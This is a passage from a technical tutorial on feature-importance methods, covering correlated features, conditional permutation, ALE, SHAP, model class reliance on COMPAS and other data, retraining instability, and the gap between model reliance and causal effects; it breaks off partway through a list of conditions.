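At a correlation of 0.99, an analyst who deleted every feature with a retraining score below 0.1 would delete both correlated features and lose everything the model had learned. Deleting one feature at a time and recomputing the scores is safer, because the remaining feature's score will jump. Hooker and colleagues warn that ordinary permutation can instead lead an analyst to keep both members of a correlated pair and discard an independent feature that would have contributed more.

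More than two features can share the same information. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* cites statistician Bradley Efron's study of gene activity in prostate cancer, in which different combinations of genes could produce the same prediction. Even ordinary permutation importance can be low in such a case. A table of pairwise correlations might not reveal the problem, because no single gene needs to have a near-duplicate.

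One remedy is to score correlated features as a group by applying the same shuffle to all their columns, which keeps each row's values of x₁ and x₂ together. In the perfect model with a correlation of 0.9, this gives the pair a score of 7.6, and shuffling the pair and retraining gives 3.8. According to Hooker and Mentch, the most reliable check they know of is to shuffle or remove the features jointly and then retrain. The single scores can't replace this check, because the two retraining scores of 0.19 add up to 0.38, only a tenth of the pair's 3.8.

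In a table of medical records, shuffling sex and pregnancy together would not create pregnant men, but it could still create a pregnant 90-year-old. Retraining the model without those two features would avoid this. In the bicycle data, a sensible group might be the two temperatures, the month and the season. The analyst has to choose which groups to test, since 14 features already form 91 pairs. A group's score also doesn't show how much each member contributes.

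### A restricted shuffle for any model

The grid method needs trees. In April 2026, Borgonovo and colleagues proposed a form of conditional permutation that works with any model:

1. Convert each feature to normal scores. The middle value becomes 0, and a value higher than 84 percent of the others becomes about 1.
2. Predict one feature's normal score from those of the other features, and record the residual for each row.
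3. Shuffle the residuals across the rows, and add each one to the prediction for its new row.
4. Convert the results back to the feature's original units.

For example, suppose the temperature in one hour is at the 60th percentile, which is a normal score of 0.25. The other features predict a score of 0.05, so the residual is 0.20. If the shuffle replaces this with a residual of −0.50, the new score is −0.45, which is about the 33rd percentile. The program then replaces the original temperature with the one at that percentile.

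An older method shuffles the residuals in the original units, which can produce impossible values, such as a humidity above 100 percent. Using percentiles avoids this because they can't leave the observed range. Borgonovo and colleagues proved that the new rows have the same distribution as the real ones if the normal scores follow a multivariate normal distribution. The bicycle data don't meet this condition because temperature rises until July and then falls. The regression in step 2 can fit this curve, but the new rows are not guaranteed to have the same distribution as the real ones.

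The researchers tested the method on the simulation with ten known coefficients. For the linked pair, the scores from the linear regression and the neural network nearly matched the researchers' target, while the forest's scores varied more. This was a favorable test because the simulated features satisfied the condition exactly.

The results on the Boston housing data are less reassuring. A variant that uses knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features designed to preserve the relationships between them, should in theory give the same score as the residual method. But for the zoning feature in the linear regression, the knockoff method gave 54 and the residual method gave 0.72, so an analyst still wouldn't know how much unique information zoning contains.

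Borgonovo and colleagues also link these scores to Sobol total indices, which engineers use to study computer simulations. A feature's total index is the variance that remains in the output, on average, after fixing all the other features:

τⱼ = E[Var(f(x) | all features except xⱼ)].

For squared error and a model that predicts perfectly, the conditional permutation score is 2τⱼ, where τⱼ is also the loss from dropping feature j and retraining. In the two-feature example, fixing x₂ leaves only the variance of r, so τ₁ is 0.19 and the conditional score is 0.38. Ordinary permutation importance is twice a different index, defined by drawing the feature's new value independently of the other features. For x₁, this second index is 1.0. When the features are independent, the two indices are equal, so both shuffles give the same score.

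### Accumulated local effects

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, introduced the small-step method on which Zhu and Apley later based their importance score. It draws a curve of a feature's accumulated local effects, or ALE. For temperature, the calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the range of temperatures into short intervals, such as 20 to 22 degrees.
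2. Take the hours whose temperatures fall in an interval. For each one, predict rentals at 22 degrees and at 20 degrees, keep the other features as they are, and subtract.
3. Average these differences within the interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest, and shift the curve so that its average is zero.

A January night at −2 degrees contributes only to the interval around −2, so the model never has to predict rentals for a hot January night. A partial dependence curve would require that prediction because it sets every row to every temperature. The program joins the short pieces from all the intervals end to end, so the resulting curve can still cover the whole range. This method also works for trees because it doesn't need slopes.

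Averaging the predictions for hours that were actually around 21 degrees would also avoid extrapolation, but it would mix the effect of temperature with everything else that changes with the seasons. In the two-feature example, the average prediction rises by 1.9 for each unit of x₁, because x₂ tends to rise by 0.9 at the same time. The ALE curve rises by 1, the coefficient of x₁, because subtracting two predictions for the same row cancels the contribution of x₂.

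### An importance score from small steps

The variance of an ALE curve over the data can serve as an importance score. A flat curve scores zero, and in the two-feature example x₁ scores 1.0. But the average in step 3 can hide interactions. In December 2025, Zhu and Apley proposed a score that keeps the differences for individual rows separate. Their program links each difference to one in the next interval, with priority given to rows that have similar values for the other features. Linking the differences across the whole range produces a set of curves, and the score is the variance across all of them.

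Zhu and Apley tried this on 17,333 hours of the Washington data with a neural network and ten features. They report square roots of the variances. Working-day status scored only 0.09 by the variance of the average curve but 0.56 by the new score, second to the hour. The difference comes mainly from an interaction with the hour, since the morning and evening peaks in rentals disappear on days off. The "feels like" temperature came third. This doesn't conflict with temperature's low rank after retraining in Hooker and Mentch's forest, because Zhu and Apley's model had only one temperature column and their score doesn't measure whether other features could replace it.

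In simulations, the new score was more reliable than ordinary permutation importance when features were correlated. One simulation had 10,000 rows and a correlation of 0.9 between the second and third features. The second should have ranked above the third because it also interacted with the first. In a random forest, the third feature ranked higher under ordinary permutation importance (2.01 versus 1.87), but the second ranked higher under the new score (1.65 versus 1.24).

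Another simulation used two features of nearly equal importance and trained a neural network on 200 rows, repeating this 100 times. The largest gap between the two features' scores in any run was 0.20 versus 0.93 with ordinary permutation, and 0.20 versus 0.38 with the new score. The new score was also faster to compute on a laptop for the larger datasets, taking at most about three seconds per feature, compared with 10 seconds to a minute for 50 ordinary shuffles.

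### The case against conditional scores

Zhu and Apley reject conditional permutation as a measure of importance because it can rank a feature with a coefficient of 0.5 above one with a coefficient of 1, as in the three-feature example. In their view, a feature's importance in an additive model should depend only on its own term. They also object to retraining because the result depends on how the analyst fits the extra models.

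Hooker and colleagues accept that conditional scores define importance differently, and they write that the right definition depends on the application. They care more about whether a score computed from a trained model matches the score from the true relationship. Ordinary permutation scores don't match when a flexible model extrapolates. In their simulations, the conditional and retraining scores didn't show the same bias.

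Much of the disagreement is about whether the score should describe the model or the data. An example is the earlier forest that predicts (x₁ + x₂)/2 when the outcome equals x₁, now with two standard normal features that have a correlation of 0.9. The small-step score is 0.25 for each feature, which correctly reflects the forest's equal use of both. Conditional permutation gives x₁ a score of 0.19 and x₂ a score of exactly zero. Once x₁ is known, x₂ adds no information about the outcome, so replacing it with another value that is plausible given x₁ doesn't increase the average error.

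If x₁ and x₂ are the two sensor readings from the earlier example, the conditional score of zero would badly mislead an operator preparing for a sensor failure, and the score of 0.25 would mislead a scientist who wants to know whether the second reading adds any information. A conditional score of zero is therefore not evidence that a model ignores a feature, even though the score is calculated without changing the model.

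### The same choice in SHAP

SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the features, require the same choice. The method starts from the average prediction, reveals the row's feature values one at a time, and averages each feature's effect on the prediction over all orders. Features not yet revealed need stand-in values, which the analyst can draw independently of the revealed values or conditionally on them. Independent draws can create unrealistic rows. In Borgonovo and colleagues' linear regression for Boston, the SHAP calculation for a house worth $8,800 included a prediction of about −$1 million, and the property tax rate received a SHAP value of $448,000. Conditional draws avoid such rows but can assign nonzero values to features the model doesn't use. Zhu and Apley show this with a model whose output equals x₁ and doesn't depend on x₂. When the two features have a correlation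 of 0.9, their formulas give average squared SHAP values of 0.39 for x₁ and 0.20 for x₂ with conditional draws, compared with 1 and 0 with independent draws.

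## COMPAS risk scores: how much reliance varies between equally accurate models

Computing any of these scores requires access to the model. Outsiders don't have that access to COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its developer, Northpointe, treats the calculation as proprietary.

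Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, studied how much COMPAS depends on race and sex by training their own models to predict the scores it gave real defendants. Many models can predict these scores about equally well while depending on race to different degrees, so one model's result could be an accident of training. The researchers therefore looked for the lowest and highest dependence among all the accurate models of a certain kind. A dependence score from a single trained forest could be an accident of training in the same way.

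### Scrambled error over ordinary error

Fisher and colleagues measure a model's dependence on a feature with a ratio:

model reliance = error with the feature scrambled / ordinary error.

To scramble a feature, they give each row the value from every other row in turn and average the resulting errors. A reliance of 1 means scrambling makes no difference, and 2 means it doubles the error. The rent tree's ordinary error is $50. Giving each apartment the areas of the other three raises the average error to about $317, so the tree's reliance on area is 6.3. Its reliance on distance is 2.3.

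Reliance can fall below 1 if a model has learned a relationship backwards, because scrambling the feature then improves the predictions. Fisher and colleagues point out that such models are usually not the best available.

Permutation importance is a difference between the same two kinds of error, so it has the units of the error, while the ratio has none. But the ratio depends on how noisy the outcome is. In a perfect linear model with squared error, a feature with a coefficient of 1 and a variance of 1 has a reliance of 3 if the noise variance is 1, but only 1.5 if the noise variance is 4, even though the model uses the feature in the same way.

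The researchers prefer "reliance" to "importance" because people use "variable importance" both for conclusions about the world and for descriptions of a model. Their measure describes how much a prediction model's accuracy depends on a feature.

### Two identical features

A small example shows how much reliance can vary without any change in accuracy. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are identical, with a variance of 1, and the outcome is

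y = x₁ + e,

where e is noise with a variance of 1. Consider the models

f = a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂.

Since x₁ and x₂ are equal in every row, f equals x₁ for every value of a, and the squared error is always 1. But raising x₁ alone by one unit raises the prediction by a, so the pseudo-coefficient of x₁ is a. Scrambling x₁ alone adds 2a² to the squared error, so the model's reliance on x₁ is 1 + 2a².

| a | Pseudo-coefficient of x₁ | Reliance on x₁ | Pseudo-coefficient of x₂ | Reliance on x₂ | Reliance on both |
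|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | −1 | 3 | 3 |

An analyst with the first model would report that x₁ has no effect on the prediction, while an analyst with the third would report that only x₁ has an effect. Both would be right about their own model, and no test on real rows could show that one model is better. In the last model, x₂ has a negative pseudo-coefficient, although it rises and falls with the outcome.

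The last column doesn't change because scrambling the two features together replaces x₁ with another row's value for any value of a. Raising both features by one unit also raises every model's prediction by exactly 1. The data determine the pair's effect on the prediction but not how a model divides that effect between the two features.

### Rashomon sets and model class reliance

Fisher and colleagues call the set of all good models a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. To define one, an analyst chooses a class of models, a reference model and a margin ε. The Rashomon set then contains every model f in the class for which

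error(f) ≤ error(reference) + ε.

Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on a feature among these models. If even the highest value is close to 1, no good model in the class relies much on the feature, and an analyst can discard it with little loss of accuracy. If the lowest value is well above 1, every good model in the class relies on it. A wide range means that reliance on the feature depends heavily on which good model is chosen.

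The three choices can change the range a lot. If x₁ and x₂ in the example have a correlation of 0.9 instead of being identical, the error of each model is 1 + 0.2(1 − a)², so the best model uses only x₁. With that model as the reference and a margin of 10 percent, a can range from 0.29 to 1.71, and the reliance on x₁ runs from about 1.2 to 6.1. If the class allows only weights between 0 and 1, the upper end falls to 3. A margin of 1 percent raises the lower end to 2.2. A published range therefore means little unless the class and the margin are reported with it.

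Dropping a feature and retraining compares two models, one of which may be inaccurate, so it can't give this range or show how heavily some other good model might depend on the feature.

No one can check every model in a large class, so Fisher and colleagues bound the range of reliance by repeatedly minimizing weighted combinations of the ordinary and scrambled errors. Each solution rules out some combinations of accuracy and reliance, which tightens the bounds. The method is practical for linear models and for some flexible models with similar mathematics, but they describe applying it to neural networks as an open problem.

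### Race, sex and COMPAS in Broward County

The researchers used public records from Broward County, Florida, on 3,373 defendants listed as African-American or Caucasian. The outcome was each person's COMPAS score for violent reoffending, not whether the person reoffended. They grouped race and sex as "inadmissible" variables, and age, number of prior offenses, and whether the current charge was a felony as "admissible" ones. They warn that these labels aren't legally precise.

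Their models were kernel regressions, not trees. Each model compares a person with each of 500 reference defendants and predicts a score from a weighted sum of the similarities. The researchers used those 500 people to define the model class and train the reference model, and used the other 2,873 to compute reliance. They set the margin at 10 percent of the cross-validated error.

| | Race and sex | Age, priors and felony charge |
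|---|---|---|
| Reliance of the reference model | 1.09 | 2.78 |
| Error ratio after retraining without the group | 0.94 | 1.87 |
| Model class reliance | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.77 to 3.61 |
| 95 percent bootstrap interval | 1.00 to 1.73 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Scrambling race and sex together raises the error of a good model in this class by at most 56 percent. Some good models don't rely on either feature, but every good model relies on the admissible features. Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play anywhere from no role to a modest one in determining the COMPAS score, and that they matter less than the admissible features.

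The two ranges don't overlap, but the bootstrap intervals, which allow for the limited sample, overlap between 1.62 and 1.73, so the comparison between the groups is slightly less secure than it looks from the ranges alone. The upper limit of 3.61 is the highest reliance of any model in the class, accurate or not, because the class excludes functions that vary too sharply. COMPAS has no such restriction, so its reliance on the admissible features could be higher.

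### Does the range include COMPAS?

The results describe kernel regressions that imitate COMPAS. To apply them to COMPAS itself, the researchers assume that at least one good model in their class relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on unmeasured proxies for them. This assumption is weaker than assuming that COMPAS is a kernel regression, but outsiders can't verify it.

Fisher and colleagues simulated one way the assumption can fail, by making the true relationship increasingly curved while restricting their models to straight lines. At moderate curvature, intervals based on model class reliance still included the true reliance at least 95 percent of the time, while ordinary bootstrap intervals began to fail. At higher curvature, both kinds failed, mostly because no good model in the class had the right reliance. More data generally made the errors worse, because the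 intervals narrowed around the wrong values. The extra protection made the model class reliance intervals two to four times as wide as the bootstrap intervals.

Northpointe has publicly disputed a related attempt to infer how COMPAS works. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), Rudin, Wang and Coker tried to reconstruct parts of the formula from Florida data. The company objected that they had mistaken an informal description in its practitioners' guide for a complete specification, and that they had counted charges, while COMPAS counts arrests. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), the researchers replied that the "informal" description was an equation. They repeated the analysis with arrests and found a somewhat clearer pattern for criminal history, but wrote that they might not get further without data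 on education, work and substance abuse.

The missing inputs also matter for the study of reliance. According to the equation in Northpointe's guide, the violence score combines age, age at first arrest, history of violence, education and work, and history of noncompliance. The kernel regressions had no columns for education and work or for history of noncompliance. Fewer inputs are missing than the 137-item COMPAS questionnaire suggests. Equivant, the company that Northpointe became part of, states in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the items aren't predictors in the risk score, and Rudin and colleagues put the number behind the violence score at no more than 26. But if education and work differ by race among people with the same age and record, COMPAS could depend on race through those inputs, and the result then rests on the untested assumption.

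Even if a model relies little on race directly, race could still have a large influence through the admissible features. Fisher and colleagues note that unequal arrest rates can make prior convictions a stand-in for race. Scrambling the race column leaves the priors column intact, so any influence race has through priors counts as reliance on an admissible feature. The evidence supports the conclusion that race and sex add little to a prediction of someone's COMPAS score once age, priors and the type of charge are known. It doesn't show that COMPAS treats Black and white defendants equally.

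### The range for a random forest

For single small trees, a program can list every good model and find the lowest and highest reliance among them. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) introduced a way to do this and noted that, for trees, the range is hard to compute without such a list. A forest of hundreds of large trees has far too many alternatives to list.

Smith, Mansilla and Goulding, in *Model Class Reliance for Random Forests* (2020), instead rearrange a forest that the analyst has already trained. To find the highest reliance on x₁, their program does the following:

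1. At each split in each tree, check whether a split on x₁ would divide the training rows in the same way. If so, use x₁ instead.
2. Group the trees that make identical predictions for every row in the data.
3. Replace every tree in a group with the group's most reliant tree.
4. Scramble x₁ and measure the new forest's rise in error.

To find the lowest reliance, the program replaces x₁ wherever another feature gives the same split, and keeps the least reliant tree in each group. Both new forests make the same predictions for the real rows as the original, so they are equally accurate on those rows. In the example with identical features, swapping features in the splits would alone turn a forest with a = 0.5 into one with a = 1 or a = 0.

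Smith and colleagues tested this on 1,000 artificial rows. The outcome depended on whether two binary features, A and B, differed, and a third feature, C, was a copy of B. Every perfect model needs A, and scrambling it cuts accuracy from 100 to 50 percent. A model can use either B or C, so scrambling either one can cut accuracy by anywhere from 0 to 50 points. The program recovered these ranges almost exactly. Ordinary permutation importance and SHAP gave each feature one number, which couldn't show that B and C were interchangeable.

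They then repeated the COMPAS analysis with forests, whose squared error was 2.73, compared with 2.86 for the kernel regression. With a similar margin, the two kinds of model gave similar ranges, and both indicated that a model can be accurate without relying on race. This makes it less likely that the earlier result was specific to kernel regression, but both analyses used the same defendants and were missing the same inputs. The range for age was much wider when the researchers admitted slightly less accurate forests than when they required identical predictions.

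On a set of breast tumor measurements, the forest was 95.7 percent accurate, and reliance on almost every feature varied widely among equally accurate forests. For each feature, there was an equally accurate forest that did not rely on it. A doctor who read a single forest's ranking could easily conclude that one measurement was essential and another useless, when a different forest would have reversed their order.

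The program can only use splits and trees available from the original forest, so the true range may be wider than the one it finds. The estimates stabilized with a moderate number of trees. Three of four reviewers recommended publishing *Model Class Reliance for Random Forests* (2020), but the NeurIPS meta-reviewer agreed with the fourth that the researchers should have compared their shortcut with retraining the model.

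### How stable is the range itself?

Model class reliance covers every good model for one dataset, but a slightly different dataset can have a very different set of good models. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) resampled an artificial 124-row dataset 500 times and listed all the good small trees for each resample, finding sometimes ten and sometimes more than ten thousand. They measured reliance as a difference, so zero means no reliance. The range for one feature ran from −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample, which suggests that a good tree can ignore it, but from 0.33 to 0.36 in another, which suggests that every good tree needs it.

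Their solution is to combine the resamples into a distribution:

1. Draw a new dataset from the original by sampling rows with replacement.
2. Find every good model for the new dataset.
3. Compute each model's reliance on the feature, and record the share of models with a reliance of at most k.
4. Repeat many times and average the shares.

Doing this for every value of k gives the Rashomon Importance Distribution. Each resample has equal weight, regardless of how many good models it contains. Suppose 8 of 10 good trees need a feature in one resample, and 4,000 of 10,000 need it in another. The average share is 60 percent, whereas pooling all the trees would give about 40 percent. To estimate a share to within t with probability 1 − δ, an analyst needs at least ln(2/δ)/(2t²) resamples, or 738 for an error of 0.05 with 95 percent confidence.

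Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on four formulas whose relevant features were known. It classified every feature correctly, but so did four simpler methods, including a forest's permutation importance when they took the median over 500 resamples. The method did better at computing ranges from one dataset that held for new ones. Its ranges included the true formula's reliance in 95 percent of tests on new data, while every alternative they tested almost always missed it for at least one feature. When they repeated the analysis on 50 independent datasets, two ranges typically had an overlap score of 0.69, where 1 means identical. Model class reliance scored below 0.55 for the noisy formulas.

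They also applied the method to 14,614 HIV-infected cells, using small trees to predict whether a cell contained a lot of HIV RNA. The gene LINC00486, which no earlier research had linked to HIV, ranked first in importance. On average, 78.4 percent of the good trees had a positive reliance on it, but the model class reliance range included zero in 96.2 percent of the resamples. These results are compatible because a single good tree that does not use the gene is enough to bring the range down to zero.

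The 78.4 percent figure weights every good tree in a resample equally, though nothing implies that the trees are equally likely to be right, so it isn't the probability that the gene affects HIV. The cells also came from only two donors, so resampling them reveals little about whether the result would hold for other people. The ranking is still useful for choosing which genes to test in expensive experiments. The method doesn't apply directly to large forests or boosted trees, because it needs a complete list of good models. In 2023, such lists were available only for small trees and for linear models and their close relatives.

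### Features that no one measured

A feature may also seem essential only because the data lack a good substitute. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to cover missing features. Suppose the true relationship between the measured features and the outcome depends on something unmeasured, such as income. The formula that holds at one income level may predict poorly for the whole population, so an analyst who considers only the most accurate models would exclude it. The researchers widen the margin until the Rashomon set includes the formulas for every income level, then widen the resulting range again to allow for sampling error and differences between income groups.

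Their main example uses data on 10,459 people from the credit-scoring company FICO. Every near-optimal small tree depends on a commercial risk score that banks often pay for. The best tree classifies 71 percent of people correctly. When the researchers lower the accuracy threshold to 68 percent, the range of reliance on the score includes zero, even if they assume that missing features cause no other distortion. A modest amount of missing information could therefore make the score replaceable. They conclude that other features "could easily replace" it, but the calculation shows only that such features could exist.

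In simulations on four datasets, including COMPAS, the ranges contained the true reliance at least 80 percent of the time, as intended. But the researchers gave the method the correct margin, which they knew because they had hidden the missing feature themselves. With real data, an analyst has to guess how much the missing information matters, so it is better to try several margins and report the one at which the conclusion changes, as the researchers did for the credit score.

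### Changing only the random seed

Most analysts don't have a program that searches for all good models, but they can train the same kind of model again. Retraining often changes the scores, because tree programs choose rows and features at random. *Local MDI+* (2025) describes different rankings from different runs as a well-known problem with importance scores for individual predictions.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, trained 50 XGBoost models on breast tumor data with 30 features, which form 435 pairs. They called a pair unstable if its importance ranking reversed more than 10 percent of the time. They found that 91 percent of the pairs were unstable by permutation importance and 41 percent by SHAP. Two measurements of tumor size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places almost half the time, close to the worst possible result. Other strongly correlated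 pairs had a stable order because one feature was clearly more important to the models.

Each model had its own training and test rows, so part of the instability came from the data. In a separate SHAP analysis, 162 pairs were unstable when the rows varied, and 102 were still unstable when only the seed changed. An analyst who fixes the seed gets the same ranking every time, but this only hides the instability.

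Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 models. On the tumor data, averages of 25 still reversed the order of the two size measurements 30 percent of the time. The researchers report no reversals with averages of 50, but they had only 50 models, so they had no second average to compare with the first. If two features are interchangeable, no number of models will reveal a correct order, and the features should be reported as tied.

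They also propose a test for whether two features have a reliable order. It divides the average gap between their scores by the gap's standard error across the models, and treats a result of at least 1.96 as reliable. But the standard error shrinks as the analyst trains more models, so the test can detect a gap too small to matter for any one of them. By the researchers' formula, a result of 1.96 from 25 models means that a single retrained model would reverse the order about 35 percent of the time. Dividing by the gap's standard deviation is a better way to check whether a ranking from one model would survive retraining.

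### What to report beside a pseudo-coefficient

An analyst can approximate model class reliance for a forest or boosted trees as follows:

1. Set aside test rows and keep them the same throughout. Fix the step size as well.
2. Train perhaps 30 models, each with a new seed and a new resample of the training rows.
3. Train a few more without the feature, and a few without the features most correlated with it.
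4. Discard any model whose test error exceeds the best model's by more than a chosen margin, such as 5 percent.
5. Compute the pseudo-coefficient and the reliance for each remaining model.

The third step matters because refitting explores only the models that the training program tends to produce. With two identical features, large forests usually divide their splits about evenly between them, so every refit would give a pseudo-coefficient near 0.5 and a reliance near 1.5. The scores would look stable, although equally accurate models have pseudo-coefficients of 0 and 1. Retraining without each copy in turn produces both of these models. A model trained without a feature has a pseudo-coefficient of 0 and a reliance of exactly 1, so if it passes the accuracy check, the feature isn't necessary for a good model.

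The minimum and maximum across the remaining models show how far the score could move, and the standard deviation across the ordinary refits shows how much it typically varies. For a signed score, the share of models with each sign also shows how well they agree on the direction of the effect. The spread across models is separate from the spread across rows within one model. A report on a rent model might read: "Adding 10 square meters raises the predicted rent by $180 on average. Across 28 refitted models with similar accuracy, this average ranged from $95 to $260. No model trained without floor area was accurate enough to include."

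*Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks* (2026) shows how informative a standard deviation can be. It reports importance scores from forests trained on 100 random splits of each dataset. In a large dataset on online students, the top feature's score averaged 0.512, with a standard deviation of 0.006. In a smaller dataset on higher education, the second- and third-ranked features averaged 0.073 and 0.064, with standard deviations of 0.030 and 0.016. If the two scores vary independently, the third feature would outrank the second in about 40 percent of splits.

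When retraining repeatedly changes the order of correlated features, a joint score for the group is more useful than a ranking. Caraker and colleagues suggest naming the group, reporting how often the order within it reverses, and telling readers to treat its members as interchangeable.

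## An energy-use model: why reliance is not a causal effect

Every accurate model of a dataset may rely on a feature that has no effect on the outcome. The feature's score then stays stable across retrained models but misleads anyone who wants to change the outcome. Zapata Gonzalez (2026), in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, studied this problem by simulating a factory, so he knew which variables affected which others.

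Each row of his data describes a batch of goods. The outcome is the batch's energy use, and the four features are its size, the number of workers (personnel), a productivity index and a measure of the material. Energy use depends directly on size and productivity. Personnel has no effect on energy use, but it rises with batch size, so batches with more workers also use more energy. Size is a confounder, a variable that influences both a feature and the outcome and so makes them move together.

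### Good predictions, poor what-if answers

Zapata Gonzalez trained six kinds of model on 8,000 batches, using all four features, and tested them on another 8,000. He then asked how much energy each batch would use if its size were 300 units. To estimate this with each model, he set size to 300 in every row, left the other features unchanged and ran the model again. An analyst computes a pseudo-coefficient the same way, but adds a step to the feature instead of setting it to a fixed value. The true values came from the simulation.

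He also trained a second version of each model to follow a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The table gives each model's total error as a percentage of total energy use.

| Model | Test error, all features | Test error, causal graph | What-if error, all features | What-if error, causal graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 3.43 | 3.55 | 11.50 | 0.74 |
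| Random forest | 7.81 | 7.64 | 8.66 | 0.68 |
| Neural network | 2.01 | 12.64 | 42.26 | 0.60 |
| Linear regression | 0.74 | 9.50 | 41.47 | 6.19 |
| Sum of one curve per feature | 0.22 | 0.15 | 10.22 | 0.41 |
| Symbolic regression | 0.75 | 0.14 | 42.35 | 0.34 |

With all features, XGBoost's error more than tripled on the what-if question. Test accuracy did not predict which models would do well on it. The random forest had the largest test error and the smallest what-if error. Linear regression was off by less than 1 percent on the test set and by more than 40 percent on the what-if question.

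The problem is clearest in symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. Its formula contained productivity and personnel but not size, so setting size to 300 changed none of its predictions. The pseudo-coefficient of size would be zero in this model, although size directly affects energy and the model's test error was only 0.75 percent.

A smaller example shows how this happens. Suppose energy use is always twice the batch size, and the factory schedules one worker-hour per unit. A model that predicts energy use by adding size and worker-hours is then perfect on real batches. If we take a 900-unit batch and change only its size to 300, the model predicts 300 + 900 = 1,200, but the true answer is 600. We would get the correct prediction if we also changed the worker-hours to 300, or if the model ignored worker-hours and predicted twice the size.

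### XGBoost with a causal graph

For the second version, Zapata Gonzalez trained a separate XGBoost model for each variable that has causes in the graph, using only that variable's direct causes as inputs. The energy model therefore used size and productivity but not personnel. To answer the what-if question, he set size to 300, predicted the features that depend on it, and passed those predictions to the energy model.

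XGBoost's test error rose from 3.43 to 3.55 percent, but its what-if error fell from 11.50 to 0.74 percent, and its average what-if error in units of energy fell from about 18,600 to about 1,200. The study doesn't separate the benefit of dropping personnel from that of updating the features that size affects.

An analyst who looked only at test accuracy could easily have kept personnel as a feature. Removing the non-causal features raised linear regression's test error from 0.74 to 9.50 percent, probably because those features had helped it approximate a curved relationship.

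The improvement was much smaller on four simulated benchmark datasets from other researchers. XGBoost's typical what-if error fell from 112 to 104 percent, which is still worse than the 100 percent error from always answering zero. Zapata Gonzalez also gave his models the correct graph in every test. In a real factory, someone would have to draw the graph from experience or infer it from data, and no one could fully verify it.

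### A hidden confounder and a measured mediator

In the simulated factory, size was at least in the table. Suppose that no one had recorded it, and that

energy = 2 × size,
personnel = size + noise,

where size has a variance of 1, the noise has a variance of 0.25, and both are normally distributed around zero. The best prediction of energy from personnel is a straight line. Its slope is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of personnel:

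2 / (1 + 0.25) = 1.6.

Personnel therefore has a pseudo-coefficient of 1.6 but a causal effect of 0, so sending some workers home would save no energy.

More data would only bring the estimate closer to 1.6. The model explains 80 percent of the variation in energy, and its reliance on personnel (scrambled error divided by ordinary error) is 7.2 / 0.8 = 9. Conditional permutation can't reduce the score because there is no other feature to condition on. Retraining without personnel raises the squared error from 0.8 to 4, so every accurate model relies on personnel. The fixes for extrapolation and unstable rankings don't help, because personnel does carry information about energy. Years of service in the Texas salary data could mislead in the same way if people in better-paid occupations tend to stay longer.

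A pseudo-coefficient can also miss a real effect. Suppose x affects y only through a third variable, m:

m = x + noise,
y = 3m + noise,

where x and both noise terms are independent and have a variance of 1. A model that sees both x and m learns to predict 3m. Raising x alone doesn't change this prediction, so the pseudo-coefficient of x is 0. But if someone raised x by 1 in reality, m would rise by 1 and y by 3. Statisticians call m a mediator. They call the 3 the total effect of x and the 0 its direct effect, which is the effect with the mediator held constant.

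If we leave m out, the model learns to predict 3x and the pseudo-coefficient becomes 3, the correct total effect. This model has a squared error of 10, compared with 1 for the model that uses m, so the less accurate model gives the better estimate of the effect of intervening on x. In the road-repair models, the quantity of work may mediate the effect of pavement condition on cost.

Total and direct effects can even have opposite signs. In the Boston housing data, house values generally rise with distance from the city's employment centers, perhaps because outer districts have less crime. But when Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, varied distance in a random forest and held the other features constant, the predictions fell as distance increased. They suggest that buyers pay more to live near the center when districts are otherwise alike, although the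 difference was substantial only very close to it.

### Breakfast and diabetes

Perturbation scores can mislead even when a feature has no confounders. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, against the doctor's instructions. In their simplified formula,

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise,

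where diabetes is 1 for the 15 percent of patients who have it and 0 for the rest, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. How much a patient ate is unrelated to whether the patient has diabetes.

Suppose a patient has a glucose reading of 130 after breakfast. If she ate 40 grams of carbohydrates, the probability that she has diabetes is about 87 percent. If she ate 80 grams, it is about 1 percent, because the meal alone can account for the high reading. A good model would learn this, so the pseudo-coefficient of carbohydrates would be negative. The model's diagnosis would be sound, but the negative pseudo-coefficient would not mean that eating more carbohydrates prevents diabetes.

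Glucose is a collider in this example, meaning that two other variables both cause it. Holding a collider constant can create an association between its causes even if they are independent. Leaving glucose out would make the pseudo-coefficient of carbohydrates zero, but the model would then be useless for diagnosis.

### When a perturbation average estimates a causal effect

Zhao and Hastie noticed that the formula for a partial dependence curve matches a standard formula in causal inference. The curve at a value x is

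average over the rows of f(x, c),

where c stands for a row's other features. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's back-door adjustment gives the average outcome if someone set the feature to x for everyone:

average over the population of E[Y | x, c].

The two agree if the model's prediction f(x, c) equals the true mean outcome E[Y | x, c] and the other features are the right ones to hold constant. The same reasoning applies to a pseudo-coefficient, which averages the difference between two such predictions. It estimates the average effect of the step when four conditions hold:

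1. The model closely approximates the mean outcome for each combination of feature values.
2. The other features block every confounding path between the feature and the outcome.
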